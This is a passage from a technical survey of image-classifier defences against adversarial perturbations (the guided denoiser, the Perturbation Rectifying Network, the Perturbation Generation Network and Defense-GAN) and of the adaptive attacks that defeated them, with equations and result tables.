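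Liao and colleagues interpret the strong correlation as evidence that the denoiser removes the attacker's noise. They think it also adds perturbations of its own that make the picture easier to classify, so they describe it as an "anti-adversarial transformer".

The loss allows many such additions because it compares only 1,000 logits, while an Inception v3 input has about 268,000 pixel values. Many changes to the image therefore don't increase the loss. In the toy example, any error pattern for which $\sum_i w_i e_i$ is zero adds nothing to the loss, however large the errors are. The denoiser can also subtract too much noise in one place to make up for noise it missed in another.

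How strongly the added perturbation can favour the correct class depends on the training target. The logits-guided loss penalises scores above and below the clean image's equally. The class-label loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, so it rewards widening that gap even after the attack's effect has been removed.

### The 2017 competition

The feature-guided denoiser was tested in a public contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference, in which teams submitted attacks and defences without seeing each other's work. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 new pictures, with the maximum change per pixel set between 4 and 16 grey levels, and then ran every defence on the altered pictures. Liao and colleagues' team entered four classifiers, each behind its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged their logits. Two of the four classifiers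 had already been adversarially trained, so the denoisers do not account for all of the entry's robustness.

The team came first among 107 defences with an average accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 92.4% for the runner-up. But *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against the attack that was most effective on it. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked 24th overall with an average of 87.2%. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, this defence randomly perturbed each image before passing it to a classifier trained on attacked images.

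The winner's average covers 725,000 attacked pictures, produced by 145 attacks. Many of these attacks were weak. Some had the harder task of forcing one particular wrong label, and even the best of these succeeded only 40% of the time across the defences. The average is therefore a useful guide to how the winner handles a typical attack by someone who cannot see the defence, but much less useful for a determined attacker, who would pick the attack that brings accuracy down to 11.8%.

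Attack researchers still use the guided denoiser as a benchmark for perturbations computed on one network and tried on another. *RaPA* (2025) counts it among the strong defences. In that paper's comparison, one older attack that aimed for a chosen wrong label succeeded against the denoiser only 0.1% of the time. Newer attacks succeed more often. RaPA's success rate against the denoiser was 10.5% above the next best, and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) also reports the highest success rate of the attacks it compared.

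### The Perturbation Rectifying Network

The attacks described so far were computed separately for each picture. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's label for most pictures it is added to. An attacker can compute it in advance and then needs no computing power during the attack. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) built what they describe as the first dedicated defence against such patterns. They required each pattern to change at least 80% of labels while either altering no pixel by more than 10 grey levels or staying within a limit on its Euclidean length.

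Their corrector, the Perturbation Rectifying Network, keeps the image at full resolution and outputs a whole picture $R(x')$. Its loss directly measures how well the classifier recovers its original prediction. With $L$ again for the classification loss, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(R(x'_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

over the rectifier's weights only. The target $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's own label for the clean picture, right or wrong, so the rectifier gains nothing by improving on the classifier. A label contains less information than the logits do. The loss never says how confident the classifier was, or which class came second.

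Computing more than about 100 universal perturbations took too long, so Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 of each type for each classifier, kept 5 for testing, and added synthetic ones to the other 20 to make 250 for training. To make a synthetic perturbation, their algorithm starts from zero and adds small random steps, each in the direction of a randomly chosen real perturbation, until the largest pixel change reaches the limit. It keeps the result if the result's Euclidean length is similar to that of the real ones. The method draws on earlier work showing that universal perturbations exploit directions in which the classifier is vulnerable for many pictures at once. The synthetic perturbations fooled the classifier somewhat less often than the real ones, but the rectifier learned faster and performed better with them.

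Although half of the training pictures were clean, rectifying clean pictures sometimes lowered accuracy by 1–2%, so Akhtar and colleagues added a detector. It converts the rectifier's change to the picture, $x'-R(x')$, into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform. A support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, then predicts from these frequencies whether the picture had been perturbed. If so, the image classifier receives the rectified picture. Otherwise, it receives the unrectified picture.

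They report four measures.

- **Gain** is the rise in accuracy on perturbed pictures, divided by the accuracy after rectification. A gain of 77% means that accuracy without the rectifier was 23% of what it was with it.
- **Restoration** is accuracy on an even mix of clean and perturbed pictures, all of them rectified, divided by accuracy on clean pictures without the rectifier.
- **Detection rate** is the share of pictures that the detector sorts correctly.
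- **Defence rate** is like restoration, except that the rectifier's output is used only when the detector reports a perturbation.

The main result is a defence rate of 97.5% for the classifier GoogLeNet. The best rates for two older classifiers, CaffeNet and VGG-F, were 96.4% and 95.5%. Half of the pictures are clean, so a system that failed on every perturbed picture could still score 50%. If GoogLeNet kept all its accuracy on the clean half, a rate of 97.5% would mean that it kept 95% on the perturbed half. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, later measured undefended classifiers on the same scale, using their own perturbations, computed by the same method. GoogLeNet scored 68.2% without a defence, so the improvement is large, but the baseline is about 68% rather than zero.

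Akhtar and colleagues also repeated the test using only pictures that the classifier labeled correctly when clean. The 97.5% rate fell to 94.9%, and the lowest rate for VGG-F was 85.9%. In the full set, changing a picture can correct a wrong label by chance, which hides some of the losses.

The rectifier transferred well only between similar classifiers. For perturbations of limited Euclidean length, a rectifier trained for VGG-F restored 91.3% of CaffeNet's accuracy, but one trained for GoogLeNet restored only 72.0%. Borkar and colleagues reported 67.7% for undefended CaffeNet on such perturbations, so the GoogLeNet rectifier helped only slightly.

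### Universal perturbations from other methods

All the perturbations in these tests came from one algorithm, which goes through a set of pictures and keeps adjusting the pattern to push each of them over a decision boundary. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, make universal perturbations differently. They look for a pattern $\delta$ that causes the strongest possible activations at $K$ layers of the classifier at once, by minimising

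$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|f_i(\delta)\|_2$$

within the budget. This needs no pictures, although the attack gets stronger if the attacker knows the normal range of pixel values or has some training pictures. They tried their patterns on GoogLeNet behind Akhtar and colleagues' rectifier. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label changed.

| How the perturbation was made | No defence | With the rectifier |
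|---|---|---|
| The algorithm used to train the rectifier | 78.5 | 21.4 |
| Strong activations, no data | 58.6 | 31.3 |
| Strong activations, pixel range known | 71.4 | 46.6 |
| Strong activations, with training pictures | 83.5 | 52.5 |

The rectifier prevented almost three quarters of the label changes caused by the familiar algorithm, but just over a third of those caused by the strongest unfamiliar one. Bilateral smoothing, a standard filter that blurs an image while keeping its edges, limited the strongest attack to 22.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 60.3%, while the rectifier lowered it only to 68.9%.

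The way Akhtar and colleagues made their training data probably explains much of this. Every synthetic perturbation is a sum of steps along the same 20 real perturbations, so all 250 patterns of each type lie in a space of at most 20 dimensions. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 dimensions. The rectifier could learn those 20 directions very well without learning anything about the rest.

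Borkar and colleagues found the same weakness with other attacks. On two of the three unfamiliar universal attacks they tested on CaffeNet, the rectifier did worse than no defence, with restoration of 66.0% against 67.0% and 73.2% against 81.5%. The rectifier was also sensitive to the size of the perturbation. Restoration was 93.6% at the training budget of 10 grey levels but fell to 60.3% at 15, where it was 54.3% without the rectifier.

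The guided denoiser had a similar problem with attacks unlike those it was trained on. Borkar and colleagues tested it in front of a ResNet-152. Restoration was 93.2% against a universal attack that uses the same kind of gradient steps as the denoiser's training attacks. Against patterns from a generator network it was 66.3%, compared with 64.0% for the undefended classifier. Changing the loss from pixels to features had solved error amplification for the attacks used in training, but it had not made the corrector effective against attacks in general.

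Borkar and colleagues' own defence repairs the features directly instead of changing the picture. A convolutional filter can amplify a perturbation by at most the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so they rank the filters in each layer by this sum. When they removed the noise from the most vulnerable half of the first layer's filters, GoogLeNet's accuracy on 1,000 attacked pictures rose from 25% to 68%, close to its 70% on the clean ones. That experiment used the clean activations, which a real defence doesn't have, so the defence estimates them with small trained networks placed after up to six layers. On the unfamiliar universal attacks, restoration was between 84.0% and 97.6%, and it was still 85.4% for perturbations of up to 25 grey levels. The defender must be able to insert networks into the classifier, which isn't necessary with a corrector placed in front of it.

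### The Perturbation Generation Network

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Butterfly Effect*, asked instead whether a small perturbation, which can make a classifier worse, could also make it better. They aimed to correct a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs with no added damage. The target was the true label $y$, so success means $f(x+r(x))=y$ rather than $f(x+r(x))=f(x)$.

Their Perturbation Generation Network has a generator, which outputs the perturbation $r(x)$, and a discriminator $D$, which receives $x+r(x)$. In APE-GAN the discriminator judged whether a picture looked clean. Here it predicts whether the fixed classifier will label the picture correctly. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the classifier's label for the perturbed picture is right and 0 if it is wrong. The discriminator and the generator minimise, respectively,

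$$\mathcal{L}_D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[g_i(D_i-1)^2+(1-g_i)D_i^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(D_i-1)^2+\gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|r(x_i)\|_1$$

where $D_i$ is short for $D(x_i+r(x_i))$. For a fixed generator, the best the discriminator can do is to output the probability that the classifier is right. The generator then changes the picture to raise that probability, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps the change small. The classifier itself supplies only a yes or no for each picture. All the gradients reach the generator through the discriminator, which starts out as a copy of the classifier with a new last layer.

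The generator's encoder is a 50- or 101-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Yoo and colleagues tested the generator on STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet subsets with 10 and 50 classes. They protected weak classifiers, trained from scratch on these small datasets, and strong ones, pretrained on ImageNet like the encoder. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly without and with the perturbation, using the 101-layer encoder.

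| Dataset | Classifier | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | ResNet-50 | 61 → 84.9 | 92.0 → 93.6 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-101 | 63 → 89.6 | 93.0 → 94.2 |
| STL-10 | VGG16 | 52 → 91.3 | 83.4 → 94.6 |
| STL-10 | DenseNet-169 | 65 → 89.7 | 95.4 → 95.9 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | ResNet-50 | 72 → 91.3 | 94.4 → 95.6 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | ResNet-101 | 71 → 88.1 | 95.7 → 96.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | VGG16 | 71 → 94.2 | 88.5 → 92.0 |
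| ImageNet, 50 classes | DenseNet-169 | 74 → 93.1 | 95.5 → 96.3 |

Across all three datasets and both encoders, the weak classifiers gained between 13 and 40 percentage points. The strong ones gained between 0.5 and 1.6, except for VGG16, which gained up to 11.2. Part of the difference is that strong classifiers have fewer errors left to correct. On STL-10, the perturbation also removed a smaller share of the strong ResNet-50's errors, 20% compared with about 61% for the weak one.

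### Correcting the picture or classifying it

These gains may come from the generator classifying the images itself. It contains a large network that has learned from ImageNet's labels, and its own training rewards only correct labels. It could recognise the object and encode the answer in a perturbation that makes the classifier output that class, so that the classifier contributes little to the decision.

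A small perturbation can be enough to correct a classifier's prediction. In *Amicable Aid*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) used the true label to run an iterative gradient attack in reverse, lowering the classification loss at each step. Changes too small to notice raised VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.6% to 100%, and two other classifiers also reached 100%. Even when the perturbations were large enough to destroy the image's visible content, accuracy was between 77.6% and 91.5%. Unlike this method, a generator has to infer the label, but producing the perturbation is easy after that.

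Networks can also learn to hide information without being explicitly trained to. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes a network that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. Because training rewarded it for recovering the original photograph, it learned to store details that the map omits as a faint high-frequency signal in areas of the map that look empty.

Several of Yoo and colleagues' results fit the suspicion. The 50-layer encoder raised the weak VGG16's accuracy on STL-10 from 52% to 92.4%, close to the 92.0% that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the same kind of network as the encoder, scored alone. The small gains for strong classifiers also fit, since these classifiers had the same ImageNet training as the encoder, so the encoder had little to add. Perturbations for different pictures of one class look alike, and Yoo and colleagues remark that those for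 foxes and those for bugs have clearly different shapes. They describe the perturbation as a summary of information from a large external dataset, which is a similar idea.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The weak ResNet-50, behind the same 50-layer encoder, reached only 78.1% on STL-10. If the generator was encoding answers in the perturbations, the classifier often failed to output them, perhaps because some classifiers are harder to steer than others. Yoo and colleagues also point out that the perturbations do not resemble the objects they help to identify, but this is weak evidence because a pattern can steer a classifier without being recognizable to a person.

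A few experiments could settle whether a correction network is secretly classifying the image. One is to add the perturbation generated for a fox to a plain grey picture, or to a picture of a bug, and see whether the classifier predicts "fox". Another is to train the encoder as an ordinary classifier and check whether the two systems make the same mistakes. The simplest is to test on classes missing from training, as Liao and colleagues did. Their denoiser still worked on those classes, which it could not have learned to identify. The Perturbation Rectifying Network had no such test, but its design makes hidden classification unlikely. It has 13 convolutional layers at full resolution, and if all of them use 3-by-3 filters, each output pixel depends on a window only 27 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture, which is enough to recognise a texture but seldom a whole object.

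Yoo and colleagues trained and tested on the same classes, so their gains could come from correcting the image, from the encoder covertly classifying it, or from both. If the gains come mostly from the encoder's classification, the encoder alone would do the job with less computation, and the perturbation is useful only where nobody can replace the original classifier.

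## 2018: Defense-GAN replaces the image with a generated one

The guided denoiser and the Perturbation Rectifying Network both did much worse on attacks unlike those they had trained on. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) instead trained a generator only on clean images. Their defense searches for the image most similar to the input that the generator can produce, and the classifier labels that image instead. Researchers call this approach purification, which means replacing the input before classification with a nearby image that is plausible under a generative model. MagNet's reformer had the same aim, but its autoencoder produced the replacement in a single pass, without a search.

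### The search

The generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into an image. Samangouei and colleagues trained it as a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train than the original. Its loss is the difference between the discriminator's average outputs for real and generated images:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_z\left[D(G(z))\right]$$

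The discriminator $D$ learns to widen this gap and the generator learns to close it. After training, the defence uses only the generator, with its weights fixed. The defence processes an incoming image $x'$ in four steps.

1. Draw $R$ random latent codes.
2. From each one, take $L$ steps of gradient descent on $\|G(z)-x'\|_2^2$, the squared pixel error between the generated image and the incoming one. Only $z$ changes.
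3. Keep the code $z^*$ with the smallest error.
4. Give $G(z^*)$ to the classifier.

The search needs several starts because the error has many local minima. If the image is a 1 and the search starts from the code for a 7, it may settle on the 7 that looks most like that 1. With 100 steps and a classifier trained on ordinary images, accuracy on clean MNIST digits was 64.4% with one start, 95.6% with ten and 97.5% with twenty.

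### Why the noise should disappear, and why it may not

The Wasserstein loss is at its optimum when generated images have the same distribution as real ones. Samangouei and colleagues also cite a result that, if training converges to this optimum and the networks are large enough, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one goes to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2\right]\rightarrow 0$$

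A clean image would then come back almost unchanged, and the classifier would lose nothing.

For attacked images, Defense-GAN hypothesizes, without proof, that the generator should be unable to reproduce the attacker's noise because it does not look like anything in the training data. Geometry makes this plausible. If the code has $k$ numbers and the image has $n$ pixel values, the generator's images form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions in an $n$-dimensional space. If the surface is roughly flat near the clean image, moving the attacked image to the nearest point on it removes the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface and keeps the part parallel to it. For random noise, the part that remains has on average $k/n$ of the original squared length, or about 13% for a code of 100 numbers and an MNIST digit of 784 pixels.

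An attacker, however, can choose noise that runs along the surface. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports adversarial images that the MNIST generator itself can produce. They were only 1.46 times as far from the originals as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. Even a perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would still mislabel it.

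The assumption about clean images fails when the generator cannot produce everything in the dataset. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, tested Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary far more than digits do. The defense cut accuracy on clean images from 95% to 44%. A one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered it only to 43%, but the classifier was already mislabeling most images.

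Even a well-trained generator can produce images that belong to no class. A continuous generator that draws its codes from a single Gaussian cannot jump between classes, so as the code moves from one that produces a 3 to one that produces an 8, the image passes through shapes in between. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) proved more generally that if the codes come from fewer Gaussian clusters than the data has separate pieces, the generator gives substantial probability to some points where real data is rare. Defense-GAN's search can end at one of these points.

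Jang and colleagues illustrated the problem with points on curves in a plane, using an invertible generator instead of a GAN. For two interlocking half-circles, they moved each test point 0.2 away from its curve and used the search to try to bring it back. On average, the point ended 0.65 from its original position, farther than the perturbation had moved it. Some searches began on the wrong half-circle and stayed there, while others left both. Using one Gaussian cluster per class and starting a search in each reduced the average error to 0.15. Training this generator requires class labels, which Defense-GAN does not need.

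Finally, the defense works only if the generated image closest in pixels to the input shows the same thing as the original. This is a reasonable assumption for faint noise but a doubtful one for fog, where the closest image may be a pale picture of something else. In the *MimicGAN* (2018) tests, heavy corruption lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.5% to as little as 7%, and plain projection onto a GAN's images could not recover the originals.

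### Results on digits and clothing

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN mainly on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of attacked pictures that one of their classifiers, model A, labeled correctly. Defense-GAN took 200 steps from each of 10 starts. The one-step attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on a substitute network, either B or E.

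| Dataset and attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-step, white-box | 21.7 | 98.8 | 19.1 | 65.1 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, white-box | 14.1 | 98.9 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| MNIST, one-step, black-box (B) | 63.4 | 93.1 | 69.4 | 96.5 |
| MNIST, one-step, black-box (E) | 54.3 | 91.4 | 67.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one-step, white-box | 10.2 | 87.9 | 8.9 | 79.7 |
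| Fashion-MNIST, one-step, black-box (B) | 51.3 | 58.6 | 54.0 | 73.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one-step, black-box (E) | 36.5 | 47.9 | 33.1 | 69.5 |

Without an attack or a defence, model A scored 99.7% on MNIST and 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST, so the 98.8% on MNIST is close to a full recovery. The 58.6% on Fashion-MNIST, however, is only 7.3 percentage points better than with no defence. Samangouei and colleagues attribute this to the attack budget, since noise of 0.3 makes the clothes hard to recognise even for people. With another classifier and 400 steps, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 88.4% at a budget of 0.1 and about 51% at 0.3.

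Adversarial training beat Defense-GAN in all four black-box rows, but its results were erratic. On MNIST, with model B as the classifier and a substitute of the same design, it scored 20.9% against Defense-GAN's 90.6%. The classifiers used with Defense-GAN in the table had also trained on the generator's reconstructions, so they were not quite the unchanged classifiers of the earlier sections. This extra training made little difference in the black-box tests with model A, such as 58.6% against 58.0% in the row for Fashion-MNIST and substitute B.

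The white-box accuracies are suspiciously high. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including computing the perturbation on a substitute network, yet Defense-GAN was more accurate against the white-box attacker on both datasets. At this budget, its accuracy against the best possible attack is at most its black-box accuracy, which was 91.4% on MNIST and 47.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

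The white-box attack was probably weak because it had to backpropagate through all 200 steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues consider this difficulty an advantage, and note that accuracy fell from 98.8% to 94.7% with only 25 steps. *Obfuscated Gradients* suggests that unrolling the search breaks the gradient, and an adaptive attack that used an approximate gradient reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%.

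### Too many steps

A longer search finds a generated image closer to the incoming one, which is not always an improvement. Let $\delta$ be the attacker's noise, so that $x'=x+\delta$, and let $d=G(z)-x$ be the difference between the generated image and the clean one. The search minimises

$$\|G(z)-x'\|_2^2=\|d\|_2^2-2\,d\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The last term is fixed. The middle term lowers the total whenever the difference $d$ points the same way as the noise, and the minimum over all possible images is at $d=\delta$, which is the attacked picture. Only the generator's limits keep the search from reaching it. Early steps mostly correct large errors, such as the wrong digit or a stroke in the wrong place. After that, much of the remaining error is the noise.

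The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of steps. Defense-GAN used ten starts, the classifier was trained on ordinary images, and the attack was a one-step black-box attack with a budget of 0.3.

| Steps | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.4 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 39.1 |
| 100 | 95.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 42.2 |
| 400 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 85.6 | 47.5 |
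| 800 | 99.4 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 46.4 |
| 1,600 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 49.5 |

On MNIST, accuracy on attacked digits peaked at around 400 steps and then fell by three points, while accuracy on clean digits kept rising. Fashion-MNIST showed no such peak, possibly because the generated image was still too far from the input image after 1,600 steps for the noise to matter much.

The best number of steps therefore depends on whether someone attacked the picture, and how strongly. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to tune without knowing the attack. This weakens their claim that the defence assumes no particular attack, although tuning $L$ and $R$ assumes much less about the attack than training on a fixed set of attacks does.

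### Reconstruction error as a detector

The error that remains after the search can also be used to detect attacks, as reconstruction error is in MagNet. Samangouei and colleagues flag an input as an attack if $\|G(z^*)-x'\|_2^2$ exceeds a threshold. The detector worked best with many steps and, especially, many starts, because a clean image also has a large error when the search gets stuck. It worked less well on small perturbations. A perturbation of 0.3 per pixel can add 0.09 to the mean squared error, but one of 8/255 adds at most 0.001, which is easily hidden by the generator's own reconstruction error.

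Lin and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by comparing the classifier's features for the original image and its generated replacement, instead of their pixels. They measured detection by the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Defense-GAN and one-step attacks, this probability was 0.99 on MNIST and 0.96 on Fashion-MNIST, but 0.88 on photographs of faces and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for the others, so smaller perturbations as well as harder images could explain the drop.

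### Faces and running time

Samangouei and colleagues tested larger images using CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, cropped and reduced to 64 pixels square. The classifiers had to tell men from women, so guessing would be right about half the time. With 200 steps and only two starts, Defense-GAN raised model A's accuracy under the one-step attack from 8.7% to 92.6%, compared with 96.5% on clean images without a defence. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the four classifiers reached between 74.7% and 82.1% with the defence. Faces are probably an easier case than CIFAR-10 because centred faces all have the same layout.

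The search is slow. On a single graphics processor of the time, reconstruction with 200 steps averaged 0.675 seconds with ten starts and 0.543 seconds with one. Extra starts add little time because they run in parallel, while extra steps must run in sequence. Samangouei and colleagues consider these times acceptable for most applications, but a purifier that needs only one pass is much faster. *PuVAE* (2019) reports that its one-pass network took 0.114 seconds for a batch of 128 MNIST images, while Defense-GAN took about 14.8 seconds. When both were limited to one second, Defense-GAN's accuracy was far below its best.

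Lin and colleagues shortened the search by training an encoder to predict a good starting code, so one start is enough. The encoder learns from the generator's own pictures, whose codes are known, so it needs no real images. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 44% to 66%, still far below 95%.

They also found that a lower pixel error did not guarantee higher accuracy. With a simpler generator, 200 steps of ordinary search reached a pixel error of 0.03 and 44% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the encoder without search had an error of 0.10 and 59% accuracy. Liao and colleagues had given up their pixel-level loss because of the same mismatch.

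### Invert and Classify

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues first published a nearly identical defence in 2017, independently of Defense-GAN, and describe it in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2019). Their Invert and Classify method also searches for the generated image nearest to the input, but it rejects the input if even that image is too far from it. For faces, they used a GAN that turns 128 numbers into a picture of 12,288 values. For digits, they used the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a related kind of generative model.

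On CelebA, the defence lowered accuracy on clean faces from 97% to 84%. Under one-step attacks computed on the classifier alone, accuracy was 82% at a budget of 0.05 and 73% at 0.2, compared with at most 1% without the defence. With the defence in place, reconstruction lowered accuracy more than the attack did at small budgets, as in Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

Jalal and colleagues also searched for pairs of generator codes that produced almost identical images but very different classifier outputs. In 57% of the pairs that were similar enough, the two images received different labels. Training the classifier on such pairs lowered this to 22% without reducing its accuracy on clean faces. By 2019 they no longer recommended projection on its own, and a version of this search had cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%.

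For ImageNet they had no suitable generator, so they tried an untrained one. This method, Deep Image Prior, fits a network with random initial weights to the incoming picture alone and relies on the network's structure to reproduce natural shapes before noise. At a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about one grey level out of 255, it raised a classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 5% to 49% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 71% to 52%. At ten times that budget, they had to stop after 100 steps because longer runs reproduced the perturbation too. Accuracy was only 35% on clean images and 30% on attacked ones.

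### Projection and trained correction compared

| | Defense-GAN | APE-GAN and the guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | clean images only | pairs of attacked and clean images |
| Attacks in training | none | a set chosen by the designer |
| Work for each picture | up to 2,000 gradient steps (200 from each of 10 starts) | one forward pass |
| Typical failure | loses detail from the picture | leaves part of the perturbation |
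| Use of the classifier in training | none | none in APE-GAN; supplies the loss for the guided denoiser |

The main attraction of projection is that it doesn't require training on attacks. APE-GAN, from Shen and colleagues, did much worse on MNIST when the attack's perturbation budget exceeded the one used in training. Defense-GAN has no such training budget, though it also gets worse as the noise grows.

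Defense-GAN reduces accuracy on clean images most when the images are varied photographs. It lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 51 percentage points, while APE-GAN barely affected it. A trained corrector receives the image's detail in its input and can pass it on, but Defense-GAN has to rebuild every detail from the latent code. The pixel-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues kept the detail but left enough of the attack to fool the classifier. Projection therefore suits digits and centred faces, while purifying varied photographs required better generative models, such as the later diffusion models.

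Although Defense-GAN outputs a whole picture, it implies a corrective perturbation like any other corrector:

$$r(x')=G(z^*)-x'=-\delta+\left(G(z^*)-x\right)$$

The first part, $-\delta$, removes the attack exactly. The second part is the error in reconstructing the clean image, and the attacker's budget does not bound its size. Defense-GAN searches for a new perturbation for each image, whereas trained correctors produce theirs from learned weights.

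The classifier doesn't influence this perturbation during either the GAN's training or the search, so the same generator can protect any classifier for the same kind of picture. But the search has the same weakness as a pixel-level loss. Haque and colleagues raised this objection to Defense-GAN, their baseline for evaluating their fog and brightness corrector.

Samangouei and colleagues suggest optionally training the classifier on reconstructions, which teaches it to tolerate the generator's errors. In theory, this should make no difference if the generator is perfect. On clean Fashion-MNIST images with 200 steps, it raised accuracy from 83.7% to 91.5%, but a defender who cannot retrain the classifier is limited to the lower accuracy.

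## 2017–2021: tests by attackers who know the defence

The early correctors got their best scores against attacks that did not take the defence into account. In 2017 and 2018, Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner attacked the corrector and classifier together in several of these systems, and most of the robustness disappeared. Other researchers then tried to repair the approach by training correctors on stronger attacks.

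### Two networks, one classifier

Let $h(x')=x'+r(x')$ be the corrected image. The defended system takes in pixels and puts out a label, so it is itself a classifier, and the corrector is simply its first few layers. If both networks have fixed weights and smooth operations, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole:

$$\nabla_{x'}L(h(x'),y)=J_h(x')^{\top}\,g$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's gradient at the corrected image, and the matrix $J_h$ contains the derivative of each corrected pixel with respect to each input pixel. An attacker who has both networks can compute the gradient through both almost as easily as the gradient of the classifier alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that using this gradient is often enough to defeat such a defence.

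A linear example shows why a good score against oblivious attacks says so little. Take the toy classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights $w_i$ of +0.01 or −0.01, where moving every pixel by 0.02 lowers the score by 2. With a linear corrector in front, the score is still a weighted sum of the input pixels, but with new weights $v_i$. The old attack and the best new attack now lower the score by, respectively,

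$$0.02\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02\sum_i |v_i|$$

Suppose each $v_i$ is again +0.01 or −0.01, and its sign matches that of $w_i$ for exactly half of the pixels. The first sum is then zero, so the corrector stops the old attack every time. The second sum is still 2, so a different pattern of pixel changes is now exactly as effective as the old attack was without the corrector. The second sum could be zero only if every $v_i$ were zero, and then the system's output would not depend on the picture.

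Real correctors aren't linear, and none of this proves that every corrector must fail. Adversarial training produces classifiers that resist attacks within a budget much better than others do. A classifier whose first layers are a corrector could be one of them, but an oblivious attack can't show whether it is.

### MagNet and APE-GAN

The table summarises the main tests. PixelDefend is a purifier much like Defense-GAN but uses a different generative model. Distances are Euclidean. Those for MagNet and APE-GAN are averages, because the attacks on them searched for the smallest change that worked and had no fixed budget.

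| Defence | Dataset | Hidden from the attacker | Size of the change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | the defence's weights | distance 2.25 | about 1% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | the defence's weights | distance 0.45 | 0% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | nothing | distance 2.17 | 0% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | nothing | distance 0.72 | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | random starting points | distance up to 4.0 | 55% |
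| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | nothing | ε = 8/255 | 9% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | nothing | ε = 4/255 | 0% |

Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet under the conditions Meng and Chen had set, without access to the weights of its autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders, searched for small changes that got past all of them, and then tested the resulting pictures on a system with 16 different autoencoders. The attack forced a randomly chosen wrong label in 99% of cases on MNIST and in all cases on CIFAR-10. The changes had to be 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than those needed to fool the classifier without MagNet, but they were still small. On CIFAR-10, the distance of 0.45 between the original and altered pictures is about two grey levels out of 255 per value if spread evenly.

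Picking an autoencoder at random did not help the defender here. An attack that works on 32 autoencoders at once probably exploits weaknesses they share, and the defender's autoencoders had them too.

Carlini and Wagner added APE-GAN to their tests because it was so similar to a defence they were already testing. This time the attacker had the corrector's weights, and an existing attack succeeded on every picture once its loss included the corrector. The corrector increased the change needed to fool the classifier by only 6% on MNIST and by 67% on CIFAR-10.

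They also looked at how the corrector changed the attacked pictures. The average distance from the originals was 4.3 before correction and 5.8 after. (These distances are larger than the ones in the table, and the paper doesn't give the dataset.) Faint lines that the attack had drawn came out stronger after correction, because the attack had made the corrector amplify them.

### How a search can hide the gradient

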